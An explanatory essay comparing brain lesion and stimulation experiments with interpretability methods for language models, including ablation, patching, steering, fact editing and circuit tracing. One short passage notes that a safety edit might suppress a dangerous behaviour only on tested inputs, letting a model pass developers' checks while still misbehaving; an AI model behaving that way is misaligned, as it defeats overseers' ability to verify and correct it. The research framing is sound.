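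In one experiment, rats learned to press a lever twice, 700 milliseconds apart. Temporarily silencing their motor cortex ruined the timing, although earlier experiments had found that rats keep this skill after losing the same area permanently. The researchers both silenced and lesioned the area in one rat, and ten days after the lesion it performed as well as it originally had.

Otchy and colleagues describe an area as "instructive" if it contributes information or computation that a behaviour needs, and "permissive" if the behaviour merely depends on the area being active. Nif appears to be permissive for adult song. Suddenly silencing an area cannot show which role it has, because the behaviour fails in both cases.

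Ablating part of a language model is more like using the drug than making the permanent lesion. The model's weights stay fixed, so later parts cannot adjust to a missing input, and indirect damage lasts as long as the ablation does. The nearest equivalent of recovery is retraining. In *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks*, Meyes, Lu and colleagues (2019) removed up to 80% of the filters (groups of units that share weights) in one layer of an image classifier. Most of the lost accuracy returned within one episode of retraining. But retraining gives a network practice that the finches did not have, so this result shows that the rest of the network could learn the job, not that it could already do it.

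### What to put in place of an activation

A surgeon can remove tissue, but an experimenter who ablates part of a network has to replace that part's activation with another value. The usual choices are zero, the part's average activation over many inputs, and its activation on a different input. The last choice is a form of activation patching.

Suppose a model has to choose between "is" and "are". One part, *N*, has an activation of 11 when the subject is plural and 9 when it is singular. Another part, *C*, always has an activation of 10. A later part computes *N* − *C* and chooses "are" if the result is positive and "is" if it is negative. Normally the result is 1 or −1 and the model is always right. If half the sentences are plural, the ablations have these effects:

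| Replacement value | Effect of ablating *N* | Effect of ablating *C* |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | Result is always −10, so the model always chooses "is" | Result is 11 or 9, so the model always chooses "are" |
| Average (10 for both) | Result is always 0, so the model has no preference | No change |
| Value from a sentence of the opposite number | The model is always wrong | No change |

Only *N* carries any information about the sentence, but setting either part to zero reduces accuracy from 100% to 50%, so *N* and *C* look equally important. *C* is permissive in Otchy and colleagues' sense, because the later part needs *C* to be present but gets no information about the sentence from it.

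The choice of replacement therefore determines what the experiment tests. Setting a part's output to zero tests whether the rest of the network, as trained, can work without that output. Replacing the output with its average tests whether the rest of the network needs the information the part carries about the particular input. Patching in the part's output from another input tests whether the difference between the two inputs passes through the part, so the result depends on which inputs the experimenter picks. For example, patching *N* has no effect if both sentences are plural.

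Replacing an activation can also put the network into a state it never normally enters. Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025), in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, warn that activations are seldom zero, so a drop in performance after setting one to zero may reflect the unusual value rather than the part's importance. In the example, zeroing *N* gives a result of −10, ten times as large as any the later part normally produces. The average is less extreme but can still be abnormal. Here it is 10, a value *N* never has on a real sentence. Patching gives the part a normal value but can still create an unusual combination of activations, because the rest of the network is processing a different sentence.

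### When the rest of the network makes up the loss

Abnormal values can make a part look more important than it is, and redundancy can make it look less important. Suppose that parts *A* and *B* both detect a plural subject, and a later part outputs 1 if either of them is active. Removing just one of them doesn't change the output, because the other is still there. Removing both reduces the output to 0. A researcher who tested one part at a time would wrongly conclude that neither matters.

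Zavaglia, Forkert and colleagues (2016), in *Technical considerations of a game-theoretical approach for lesion symptom mapping*, argue that, strictly speaking, researchers can infer what each brain region contributes only by testing every combination of damaged and intact regions. They use the Shapley value, a way of dividing credit from game theory. A part's Shapley value is the average amount by which adding it raises the output, taken over every possible order of adding the parts one at a time. Whichever of *A* and *B* is added first raises the output by 1, and the other adds 0, so each has a Shapley value of ½. This is a much more sensible answer than the zero each part gets when it alone is removed.

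Testing every combination of parts quickly becomes impractical. Zavaglia and colleagues divided each half of the brain into eight regions, which gives 256 combinations. They had only 77 patterns of damage for the left half and 72 for the right, so they used a machine-learning model to predict the other results. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, or about 2 × 10⁴³ combinations. Researchers therefore have to test a sample or use what they know about the weights to choose which heads to remove together.

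Real brains have redundant parts. Hu and colleagues describe an experiment on mice in which neurons on both sides of the cortex became active before a planned movement. When researchers briefly silenced one side, its activity pattern quickly recovered, but after they silenced both sides, the pattern did not recover before the mouse had to move. Either side could maintain the plan and help restore the other. *Robustness and fault tolerance make brains harder to study* (Srinivasan and Stevens, 2011) describes a breathing network whose output stays the same as individual neurons are removed, until a critical number are gone.

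Artificial networks show the same pattern. In a small network that reads handwritten digits, Meyes and colleagues found that removing two units together did more damage than the two single removals added up. *Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer* (2026) found that removing a readable unit from a language model barely changed its predictions, and attributed this to "redundancy, not irrelevance". Removing the corresponding direction, which took the feature away from every unit that carried it, did 148 times as much damage as removing a random direction of the same length.

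*A* and *B* are both active all the time, but a network can also compensate through parts that change what they do after an ablation. Suppose a model gives the correct answer a score of 10, and one attention head contributes 3 of those points. If we remove the head but hold every later part at its original activation, the score falls to 7. If we let the later parts respond, they might add 2 points, bringing the final score to 9. The head's direct effect is 3, its total effect is 1, and the difference of 2 is the amount of self-repair. An experimenter who measured only the final score would underestimate the head's contribution by two thirds.

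Researchers discovered self-repair by accident. In 2022 Kevin Wang and colleagues studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...". They found several heads that copy "Mary" to the output. When they ablated these heads, other heads that had contributed little took over, and the model's preference for the right name fell by only about 5%. They called the replacements backup heads.

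In 2023 McGrath and colleagues at Google DeepMind found that when they ablated one attention layer in a model recalling facts, a later one compensated. They named this the "hydra effect", after the mythical monster that grew new heads when one was cut off. Some late layers normally lower the score of the most likely token, and after the ablation they lowered it less. The effect occurred even in models trained without dropout, a method that randomly switches units off during training and so might be expected to teach a network to compensate.

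In 2024, Rushing and Nanda measured self-repair more broadly by ablating individual heads in several families of models, using ordinary text instead of one type of sentence. Compensation was common but usually incomplete. It varied greatly between inputs and sometimes overshot, so the model did better without the head. The model's final normalisation step, which rescales the running state to a standard size, restored up to about 30% of a head's direct effect. Removing a head can shrink the state, and the rescaling then amplifies what remains.

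"Self-repair" is therefore another misleading biological term, because it suggests that the system detects damage and responds to it, as HVC did when its neurons adjusted their excitability. Rescaling does neither. It applies the same arithmetic to every input, whether or not anyone has removed a head.

An ablation can have little effect because of self-repair or because the removed part contributed very little to begin with. *A Study of Crosslinguistic Influence in Language Models* (2026) reports that ablating random units across attention and ordinary layers reduced accuracy by less than 1%, and attributes this to self-repair. Either explanation could be right, and the researchers would need to compare direct and total effects to tell which.

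### A language network in a language model

Some researchers have borrowed a complete experimental design from neuroscience. Neuroscientists find the brain's language network using a comparison called a localiser. They compare a person's brain activity while reading sentences with their activity while reading lists of made-up words. The regions that respond more to sentences also respond to spoken language, but not to mathematics or music.

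AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025), in *The LLM Language Network*, applied the same localiser to 18 language models. They chose the units that best distinguished sentences from lists of non-words and set them to zero. This harmed performance on language tasks much more than zeroing the same number of random units. The chosen units also predicted recordings from the human language network better than random units did.

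The random units are a useful control, since removing any 1% of a model might do some harm. But Hanna and colleagues argue that random units are the wrong comparison. Language models contain a few outlier units whose activations are up to 20 times as large as those of other units in their layer. The activations of these outliers could easily differ a lot between sentences and non-words. Even storing their values imprecisely can ruin a model, so zeroing them would do severe damage whether or not they had anything to do with language.

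Outliers have not been shown to explain the result. The localiser should favour large units less if its score for differences takes each unit's variability into account. A better control would zero units that are just as large but do not prefer sentences. If zeroing the sentence units still did more damage, outliers could not explain the difference.

The localiser has since had mixed results. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) used it to find units that respond to particular points of grammar in seven models. Removing the top 1% reduced performance on a grammar test by 7.61% on average, compared with 1.68% for random units. But removal did not do the most damage on the grammar points whose units responded most consistently.

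In *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks*, Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues (2025) tested other abilities in 16 models, five of which also process images. To find units for reasoning about other people's beliefs, they compared ten stories about a false belief with ten about an out-of-date photograph. To find units for mathematics, they compared hard sums with easy ones. They then zeroed the 1% of units that each localiser ranked highest, and compared the damage with that from zeroing random units and from zeroing the lowest-ranked 1%.

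Removing the highest-ranked units did not do significantly more damage than removing the controls on any of the six tests. On one mathematics test, removing the lowest-ranked units did significantly more damage. Removing the "mathematics" units also harmed reasoning about beliefs more than removing the units chosen for reasoning about beliefs. Jamaa and colleagues suggest that twenty short stories may be too few to find the right units. Still, two of these researchers had worked on the original study, and their results are a good reason not to assume that a localiser will work for anything else because it works for language.

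Hanna and colleagues also looked for a language network, using patching to find the connections that five models need for each of ten tasks. Five tasks tested the form of language, such as making a verb agree with its subject, and five tested its use, such as recalling a capital city. If models had a single network for linguistic form, the form tasks should share many connections. The typical overlap between two form tasks was only 0.15, on a scale where 1 means identical, compared with 0.11 between a form task and a use task. However, the connections for one form task could perform other form tasks better than use tasks. The form tasks may have something in common, but it does not look much like a distinct region.

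### Comparing damaged models with stroke patients

*Stroke Lesions as a Rosetta Stone for Language Model Interpretability* (Fridriksson, Newman-Norlund and colleagues, 2026) compares damaged models directly with damaged brains. The researchers started with a database of 410 people who had lost some of their language after a stroke. They had enough data to analyse 214 for picture naming and 184 for sentence completion. They knew how often each person made different kinds of error, such as saying "goat" for a sheep (a semantic error) or "sheeb" (a phonemic one). They trained a statistical model to predict from these proportions how much damage the person had in each of 24 brain regions. Its accuracy was modest, with an *R*² of 0.26 for the best-predicted region.

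They then damaged a language model that can also process images. They multiplied some of the weights in one layer by random amounts, rather than removing anything, and varied the layer, the share of weights and the strength of the noise. They gave the damaged model the same tests as the patients and fed its error proportions into the statistical model, which returned a predicted brain lesion. They then found the five patients whose errors were most similar to the model's and checked whether the predicted lesion was more like theirs than like those of five random patients.

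It did in 67% of about 2,000 conditions for picture naming and 68% of about 2,200 for sentence completion, where chance would give roughly half. On average, the correlation between the predicted and actual lesions rose by only 0.013 for naming and 0.071 for sentence completion.

The language model enters this comparison only through its error proportions. If someone had made up the same proportions, the statistical model would have predicted the same lesion and the researchers would have selected the same five patients. The comparison therefore shows that the link between errors and lesions in patients still holds for the mixtures of errors that a damaged language model makes, but it doesn't test whether any layer of the language model corresponds to any part of the brain.

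Fridriksson and colleagues acknowledge part of this problem. The model's semantic errors led to predicted damage along one of the brain's two main language pathways, and its phonemic errors to predicted damage along the other. They note that this split may simply come from the patients used to train the statistical model. As a better test, they propose starting with patients' errors and checking whether different kinds of patient consistently match damage to different layers. Two of the researchers have stakes in companies that hold patents on the method.

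The most useful finding for interpretability may be that semantic errors were most common when the noise affected roughly layers 8 to 20 of the model's 40, while damage to the first five layers had little effect. This is a simpler result that needs no brain scans. Clinical tests distinguish types of error that an overall accuracy score would combine, and researchers could use them in ordinary ablation experiments too.

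### What a well-controlled ablation establishes

If replacing a part's activation with its average harms a behaviour, and replacing equally large activations elsewhere does not, then the behaviour depends on what that part normally carries, at least in that model and on those inputs. This is a causal finding, which recording alone cannot establish. If the same ablation leaves other, equally difficult behaviours intact, the dependence is also specific to that behaviour. If the ablation does not harm the behaviour, it supports a much weaker conclusion, unless the experimenter has also removed likely backups.

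Even a specific effect shows only that the part is needed. Hanna and colleagues point out that the part may not be sufficient, since an ablation can spoil a task without removing most of the parts involved. To test sufficiency, researchers keep the parts they have identified and replace everything else.

Hu and colleagues distinguish a part's causal relevance, which an ablation can establish, from its causal role, the operation it performs. They recommend stating the proposed operation in advance and working out what else should change if the proposal is right. For example, if *N* represents whether the subject is singular or plural, patching it from a singular sentence into a plural one should change "are" to "is" and "run" to "runs", but not "run" to "walk". If the verb's meaning also changed, *N* would still be relevant to choosing the verb, but it would be wrong to call it "the part that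 represents number".

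## If pushing an activation changes behaviour, has the behaviour been located?

Ablation removes activity. Researchers can also add activity and see whether this causes a behaviour that the input alone would not have. If it does, that does not by itself show that the behaviour comes from where they added the activity. Neuroscientists have long faced the same problem of interpretation, because an electric current in one small spot of the brain can change what an animal does.

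### A current among the face neurons

For *Microstimulation of inferotemporal cortex influences face categorization*, Afraz, Kiani and Esteky (2006) trained two macaques to look briefly at a noisy picture and report "face" or "not a face" by moving their eyes to one of two targets. The researchers used an electrode to find small clusters of neurons that responded more to faces than to other things. On some trials they then passed a weak current through the electrode for 50 milliseconds, a technique called microstimulation.

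At 19 of 31 face-selective sites, the current made the monkeys answer "face" significantly more often. It did so at only one of the 55 other sites, and that one had narrowly missed the cut-off for selectivity. More selective sites produced larger shifts, but only when the current arrived at about the time these neurons normally respond to a picture. The monkeys received less juice because of the extra "face" answers, so they had no incentive to give them.

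Like an ablation, this is stronger evidence than a recording. Such experiments rely on an account of causation that Millière and Buckner describe in *Interventionist Methods for Interpreting Deep Neural Networks*, in which one thing causes another if changing the first, with everything else held fixed, would change the second. A recording leaves open the possibility that a picture of a face excites these neurons and separately leads to the answer "face". Here the experimenters produced the extra activity, so the picture cannot explain it.

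Even a weak current excites many neurons at once, and the monkeys in the experiment had only two possible answers, so a current that made things look rounder might also have led them to answer "face". Moeller and colleagues later stimulated face-selective patches while monkeys judged other objects. According to the abstract in Neuroscience News' *Altered Perceptions*, the current changed how the monkeys perceived some of these, including apples, cartoon houses and even certain objects that did not normally activate the patch. *Playing the electric light orchestra*, a review of stimulation in the visual cortex, maps some sites where a current shifted monkeys' choices towards the stimuli that the neurons there respond to most strongly, and others where it did not.

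"These neurons produce face judgements" could mean any of three things:

- **Sufficient under stimulation.** Activating the neurons artificially is enough to produce the judgement. Afraz, Kiani and Esteky showed this for noisy pictures.
- **Normally used.** The brain relies on these neurons when nobody is interfering. To test this, researchers have to suppress them, as Afraz, Boyden and DiCarlo (2015) did in *Optogenetic and pharmacological suppression of spatial clusters of face neurons*, where they report a causal role in telling male faces from female ones.
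- **Uniquely responsible.** No other part does the job or could be made to do it. To test this, researchers have to try other places.

### How to push a model

Steering is the closest thing to microstimulation in a language model. The researcher first needs a direction *v* for a concept such as politeness, and can find one by subtracting average activations, as in the studies of pain and emotion. While the model is writing, the researcher then replaces the layer's activation *x* at each token with

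*x*′ = *x* + *αv*

where *α* sets the strength of the push. For example, if *x* = (2, 1), *v* = (0.6, 0.8) and *α* = 5, then *x*′ = (5, 5). Later layers carry on from *x*′ as usual, and a negative *α* pushes the model away from the concept.

Activation patching instead copies activity from another run of the model. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, give the example of saving one part's activation on "The Eiffel Tower is in" and copying it into a run on "The Colosseum is in". If the model now answers "Paris" instead of "Rome", the part matters to the choice of city. A researcher can also patch a single direction *v* of length 1 and leave the rest of the activation alone:

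*x*′ = *x* + (*v*·*x*ₛ − *v*·*x*)*v*

Here *x*ₛ is the saved activation. The term in brackets is the difference between the two runs along *v*.

The best-known demonstration of steering came in May 2024, when Anthropic let the public talk to "Golden Gate Claude" for a day. This was Claude 3 Sonnet with the dictionary entry for the Golden Gate Bridge held at a high value. When someone asked how to spend ten dollars, it suggested driving across the bridge and paying the toll. In earlier experiments, Anthropic had made the model describe itself as the bridge by holding the entry at ten times its normal maximum.

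The demonstration was convincing evidence that pushing the entry's direction is enough to produce the behaviour, and that the entry was well labelled. It was weaker evidence about what Claude does when someone asks an ordinary question about San Francisco, because the entry never becomes that active without intervention. The steering experiments on Claude's emotion vectors have the same limit.

### How well steering works

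Later evaluations found steering less reliable than the bridge example suggested. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) reviews experiments in which the same vector had a strong effect on some inputs, none on others, and the opposite effect on a few. Slightly rewording a prompt could weaken the effect, and strong pushes made the text worse.

The broadest comparison is *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), which tested 23 methods on two versions of Google's Gemma 2, using up to 500 concepts. It measured how clearly the concept came through and any damage to fluency, knowledge, mathematics, truthfulness and safety. AxBench, a 2025 benchmark, checked for side effects only in fluency and instruction following.

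No steering method made the model express the concepts more strongly than a well-written prompt did without also doing more damage overall. Stronger pushes generally increased both the intended effect and the side effects. When Yang and colleagues switched from English to other languages, the intended effect often survived, but the replies became less fluent and less relevant. Gemma 2 dates from 2024 and both versions tested are small, so the balance may differ in current models. An advantage of steering over prompting is that a researcher can increase it gradually, beyond the strength that prompting reaches.

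If a push has side effects, that is a reason to doubt that the direction represents only the concept it is labelled with. But even a push with no side effects would not show whether the model uses that direction when it isn't being pushed, or whether a push somewhere else would have worked as well.

### Editing a fact where it is not stored

Meng and colleagues (2022) developed causal tracing, a method for finding facts in a model, and ROME, a method for changing them. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested whether causal tracing helps with changing facts.

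Causal tracing is a form of patching. In one example, a model completing "The Space Needle is in the city of" gave "Seattle" a probability of 0.923. Adding random noise to the tokens for "The Space Needle" cut this to 0.001. The next step is to restore the original activations at one token in a few neighbouring layers and measure how much of the probability comes back. The more it recovers, the more information about the fact those activations seem to carry.

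ROME changes the weights of one layer so that the model gives a new answer, such as a false location for a building. If tracing shows which layers store a fact, edits to those layers should work best. Hase and colleagues checked this for 652 facts in the language model GPT-J. At layer 6, the usual place to edit, the correlation between the tracing effect and the success of the edit was −0.13. In most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%.

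Those figures are less dramatic than they look, because ROME achieved more than 96% of the possible change in every layer tested except the last, leaving little variation for tracing to explain. But Hase and colleagues also tested three other editing methods, and tried erasing or strengthening facts instead of replacing them. Tracing never explained more than an extra 3.2% of the variation.

"Does Localization Inform Editing?" suggests that an edit in one layer can override what other layers contribute, since every layer adds to the same running state. If so, causal tracing may correctly identify where the model carries a fact, and the editing method ROME may still change that fact by editing a different layer. A successful edit would then be poor evidence that the edited layer stored the fact.

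*Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (Wang and Veitch, 2025) tests unique responsibility more directly. It starts from an earlier finding that steering 16 of a model's 1,024 attention heads makes its answers more truthful. Those 16 had been chosen using a probe, because their activations best distinguished true answers from false ones. Steering them worked much better than steering 16 random heads, which looked like good evidence that truthfulness was located in them.

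But the heads were chosen by probing the same activations that supplied the steering directions, so the comparison may have favoured the chosen heads. Wang and Veitch instead trained the best edit they could find for each set of heads. The random heads often did as well as the chosen ones, and about as well as an edit free to use every head. They also tried 24 random heads one at a time and found five that worked just as well alone. None of the five had stood out in the probe results. At most one of these heads could be *the* location of truthfulness, and the edits give no reason to pick any of them.

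### A pathway the model does not use

Makelov and colleagues showed that a patch can also fail to show what a network normally uses. Their simplest example is a network that outputs its input, *x*. Its three middle units have activations (*x*, 0, *x*), and its output is twice the second activation plus the third.

The third unit carries the signal. Makelov and colleagues call the first unit's direction "disconnected" because the unit changes with the input but doesn't affect the output. They call the second unit's direction "dormant" because the unit could change the output but is 0 for every input.

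Now run the network on 1, and patch in activity from a run on 5 along a direction halfway between the first two units, *v* = (0.71, 0.71). The third unit stays at 1 throughout, so we need only two dimensions:

1. The first two units are at (1, 0) in the current run and (5, 0) in the saved one.
2. Along *v*, these points have values of 0.71 and 3.54, a difference of 2.83.
3. Adding 2.83 times *v* moves the current point by (2, 2), from (1, 0) to (3, 2).
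4. The output is now 2 × 2 + 1 = 5.

Patching along *v* makes the network behave exactly as if its input had been 5, but this doesn't show that the network stores the number there. The patch works only because it turns a difference in the first unit, which nothing downstream reads, into activity in the second, which is 0 in both runs. Patching either unit alone changes nothing, and patching both completely gives (5, 0), which leaves the output at 1.

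Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 small when the model had to work out whether John gave the drink to Mary. They used distributed alignment search, which trains a direction so that patching it changes the output in a chosen way. In a layer that earlier work had found unimportant to the task, patching the trained direction reduced the model's preference for the right name by 46.7%. After they removed the part of the direction that no later part of the model uses, patching the rest reduced the preference by only 13.5%. Patching the whole layer slightly strengthened the preference.

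Dormant pathways may also help explain Hase and colleagues' result. Makelov and colleagues showed that, in many layers of a larger GPT-2, a ROME edit has nearly the same effect as intervening on a single direction. An edit could therefore work by activating a dormant pathway in a layer that never held the fact.

### Is it an illusion?

Makelov and colleagues call this an interpretability illusion and expect it to be common. It requires only one direction along which activations differ between inputs and another that could affect the output, and most layers probably have both. They found such directions even after replacing the layer's weights with random numbers, which makes it hard to believe that training created the pathway for the task.

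Wu, Geiger and colleagues, some of whom developed distributed alignment search, responded in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024). They agree that the geometry is common but reject the word "illusion", because the pathway is a real fact about the network. They also find the evidence from GPT-2 weak, since the patch changed only 4.2% of the model's answers. In an experiment on facts, Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair, and Wu and colleagues say such a direction would probably not work for other facts.

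Their most technical objection is that the test for illusions can reject a genuine direction. In the three-unit network, they removed the unread part of the third unit's direction, and patching what was left had only 20% of the original effect. The same calculation for the misleading direction *v* gives 40%, so in this network the test makes the genuine direction look worse. Patching the whole of the first two units is a better check, and it exposes *v* as misleading.

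*Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) turns that check into a general method. It compares the effect of patching a direction with that of patching the entire activation at the same place, which involves no training. If patching the direction changes the output more than patching the entire activation does, patching the rest of the activation must push the output back. In the example, patching along *v* raises the output by 4, and patching along the direction at right angles to it, (0.71, −0.71), lowers it by 4, so patching both units completely leaves the output unchanged. The effects add up exactly in a linear network like this one and approximately in a real one.

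Trained directions often change a model's answer more than patching the whole activation does. On film reviews, a direction in one small model moved the answer three times as far as patching the entire final state. The usual training rewards larger effects without limit. When Tanyel and Ayvaz instead trained directions to match the whole activation's effect, most of the excess disappeared. They conclude that a larger effect from a trained direction is not, by itself, stronger evidence.

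They do not settle the dispute over the word "illusion", but their comparison helps to separate what a network can do from what it normally does. Wu and colleagues are right that a dormant pathway shows something the network can do. But a researcher who says "the model stores the number here" is usually making a claim about what the network normally does, which a dormant pathway does not show. Researchers could test that claim further by suppressing the direction on ordinary inputs, though self-repair could hide the direction's importance.

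Neuroscientists have no equivalent of patching the whole activation, because nobody can copy a brain region's entire state from one moment to another. *Trading places*, an essay in The Transmitter, argues that these findings should also make neuroscientists more cautious about inferring a behaviour's location from the effects of stimulation.

### Control without a location

Much of this matters less to someone who only wants to change a model. Makelov and colleagues say that using a dormant pathway is not a flaw when editing a fact, because an edit is meant to alter the model. Prompting did best overall in Yang and colleagues' comparison, and nobody thinks a prompt locates a behaviour. An engineer who wants more polite replies can judge a method by its effects and side effects.

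Location may still matter when the goal is to remove a dangerous behaviour. Tanyel and Ayvaz point out that an edit trained to suppress such a behaviour might work through a route the model does not normally use, leaving the model's own route in place. They have not tested this. If it happens, the edited model could pass its developers' tests and still misbehave on an input the edit does not affect.

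## Is a circuit in a model a mechanism in the sense neuroscientists mean?

Removing or adding activity in one part can show that the part matters to a behaviour, but explaining the behaviour usually takes several parts and the connections between them. Neuroscientists and interpretability researchers both call such a set of connected parts a circuit, though they use the word for different things.

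In neuroscience, a circuit consists of cells joined by synapses, and it exists whether or not anyone is using it to explain a behaviour. The clearest case is the roundworm *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons. According to *Structural Properties of the Caenorhabditis elegans Neuronal Network*, researchers can identify the same neurons in every worm, and the connections between them vary little. In larger brains, neuroscientists identify types of cell instead of individual cells. *A cortico-collicular pathway for motor planning in a memory-dependent perceptual decision task* describes two such types in the premotor cortex of mice: neurons that project to the thalamus, which help to keep a planned movement in mind, and neurons that project to the brainstem, which are more involved in carrying it out.

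A circuit in a language model depends on which behaviour researchers choose to explain. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges, Hanna and colleagues, 2024) defines a circuit as the smallest part of the model's computation that is faithful to the model's behaviour on a task. The task consists of a set of inputs, the expected outputs and a way of scoring the model's outputs, so changing any of these may change the circuit.

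A transformer also has no equivalent of a missing synapse, because every attention head adds to the same running state and every head in a later layer reads from it. GPT-2 small has 12 layers of 12 heads, which makes 9,504 pairs in which the first head could influence the second. Researchers therefore cannot find a circuit by looking up which heads are connected. They have to measure how much each connection matters for the task and choose a cut-off, so the circuit leaves out connections that exist but matter less.

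### How GPT-2 small chooses "Mary"

One of the best-known circuits in a language model comes from *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), the study that uncovered backup heads. Wang, Variengien and colleagues wanted to explain how GPT-2 small chooses "Mary" to follow "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". "Mary" is the indirect object of "gave", and a simple procedure finds it: list the names so far, drop any name that appears twice, and output the one left.

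On 100,000 sentences built from 15 templates, the model scored the right name above the wrong one 99.3% of the time. The gap averaged 3.56, and because the scores are logarithmic, a gap of that size makes the right name about 35 times as probable as the wrong one. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports an accuracy of only about 80% for the same model on this task. The two figures need not conflict, since a model can score "Mary" above "John" and still score some other word highest.

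Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output using path patching, a form of activation patching that changes what one head passes to another while leaving its other effects alone. They took the replacement activations from sentences with three unrelated names, in which no name repeats and no answer stands out. They concluded that the model works in three steps:

1. At the second "John", duplicate token heads attend to the first "John" and write its position into the running state. Induction heads do the same job by another route, with help from previous token heads, which store the name "John" at the word that follows it.
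2. At the final word, "to", four S-inhibition heads (S stands for subject) fetch this information from the second "John". Their output makes later heads attend less to "John".
3. Three name mover heads, also at "to", attend mostly to the remaining name and copy it to the output.

Wang and colleagues tested these roles separately. To find out whether the name mover heads copy names in general, they calculated what each would output if it attended entirely to a given name. That name was among the top five tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

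They also tested whether the heads in step 1 pass on the name "John" or the place where "John" first appeared. When they patched in these heads' outputs from sentences with altered position information, the damage was at least 88% as great as from patching the S-inhibition heads themselves. When they used sentences with a different repeated name in the same position, the damage was less than 8% as great. The heads in step 1 therefore pass on mainly a position, much as a program can pass the address of a variable instead of its value. This is the kind of evidence Hu and colleagues ask for, because it tests what operation a part performs as well as whether the part matters.

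The circuit also contains two heads that lower the score of the correct name. Wang and colleagues speculate that these "negative name movers" help the model hedge, which would reduce its loss when it predicts the wrong name.

### What the circuit left out

Including the backup heads, the circuit has 26 heads in seven classes. To measure its faithfulness, Wang and colleagues kept these heads running at the relevant words and replaced all other head activity with averages from sentences with three unrelated names. They took each average over sentences from the same template, which preserved grammar but removed information about which name repeats. The model's average preference for the right name fell from 3.56 to 3.10, so the circuit achieved 87% of the full model's performance.

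That figure depends on parts of the model outside the circuit. Wang and colleagues left the model's ordinary layers of units running throughout, and when they removed all but the first of these layers, the model could not do the task at all. Their circuit explains how attention heads move information about names, but not what those layers contribute.

Faithfulness can also miss redundant parts. If a model has two copies of a circuit and either is enough, one copy alone will get a perfect score. Wang and colleagues therefore added a test of completeness. They removed the same heads from the circuit and from the full model, and checked whether performance fell equally in both. With heads chosen at random or by class, the results were similar. But when they searched for the combination of heads whose removal made the results differ most, they found a gap of 3.09, almost as large as the full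 model's preference for the right name. A simpler circuit, without the backup and negative heads, had scored about as well on faithfulness as this one.

Knowing the circuit did help to predict a mistake. If the model finds the answer by dropping the repeated name, repeating both names should cause errors. Wang and colleagues tested this by adding a sentence in the middle of the passage, such as "Mary had a good day", so that both names appeared twice. The model then ranked the wrong name higher 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. The rate was only 0.4% when the added sentence mentioned John, the name already repeated, so the extra sentence alone did not cause the errors. Wang and colleagues admit that someone could have thought of this test without knowing the circuit. They also found that the S-inhibition heads behaved differently on these passages, in a way their account does not explain.

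The circuit is so well known that GPT-5 can describe it when asked, as *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) shows. GPT-5's answer gets the main roles right but credits the work to Anthropic, although Wang and colleagues were at Redwood Research and Berkeley. An AI agent that appears to discover this circuit may be remembering it, so the circuit is a poor test of whether agents can find new ones.

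### Attribution graphs

An attention head is a large component, and the same head may do unrelated jobs in different texts. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) therefore builds circuits from features. The method, developed at Anthropic, uses a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder. The transcoder reads the running state at one layer and uses a few dictionary entries to predict what the units in that layer and all later ones will add, rather than rebuilding the activations it receives.

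Replacing the model's units with these predictions gives a "replacement model". For a small 18-layer model, the largest version had 10 million features, and its most likely next token matched the original's on 50% of test prompts. (The test used prompts that the original got right with less than 80% confidence, so it left out the easiest ones.)

Matching the original model only half the time is not enough to explain a particular answer, so Ameisen and colleagues make two adjustments for each prompt. They add an error term wherever the prediction differs from the real activations, and freeze the attention weights at the values the original model computed. The adjusted model then gives exactly the same output as the original, but because the adjustments guarantee this match, it is not evidence that the two work in the same way.

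The attribution graph shows which features were active and how much each contributed to the others. The weight of an edge is the activation of one feature multiplied by the strength of its connection to the next. For example, when the 18-layer model completed "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG", the graph had three main paths, which led from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" to features for saying D, A and G in the right positions, and then to the answer.

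The error terms appear in the graph as nodes with outputs but no inputs. In one representative graph for the 18-layer model, about 61% of the influence on the answer came from the words of the prompt, and the rest began at error nodes. The graphs are least useful on unusual text. When Claude refused a request, written in scrambled letters, for malicious software, almost every node over the scrambled words was an error node, so the researchers could not trace the source of the refusal.

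Because attribution graphs freeze attention, they also do not show why a model attended to a particular word. If a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later stops at "Aunt", a model can predict "Sally" by finding the word that followed "Aunt" before. The graph shows "Sally" in the prompt leading to "Sally" in the answer, but not how the model found it. The older work on attention heads explains this, and Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that their method may be a step backward in such cases. Attribution graphs also leave out inactive features by default, although an answer can depend on one feature having suppressed another.

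A graph can show a connection that the model does not have. Given the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", a version of the method that treats each layer separately found a chain of seven features, all for Copenhagen. The cross-layer version combined these into features at the first layer. The result is much easier to read, but a neuroscientist who drew one synapse in place of a chain of seven cells would have the anatomy wrong.

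Ameisen and colleagues therefore treat their graphs as hypotheses and test them by changing features in the original model. Inhibiting one feature affected others roughly as the graphs predicted (a rank correlation of 0.72). The same change had similar effects in the original and adjusted models one layer later, but increasingly different effects after that. Anthropic says in its release announcement for the tools, *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025), that the graphs "(partially) reveal" the steps behind an output, which seems a fair description.

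### How many circuits are there?

Researchers usually speak of finding *the* circuit for a behaviour, which assumes that there is only one. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) warns that different methods can give different circuits for the same behaviour. This could mean that some methods are inaccurate or that several circuits are equally correct.

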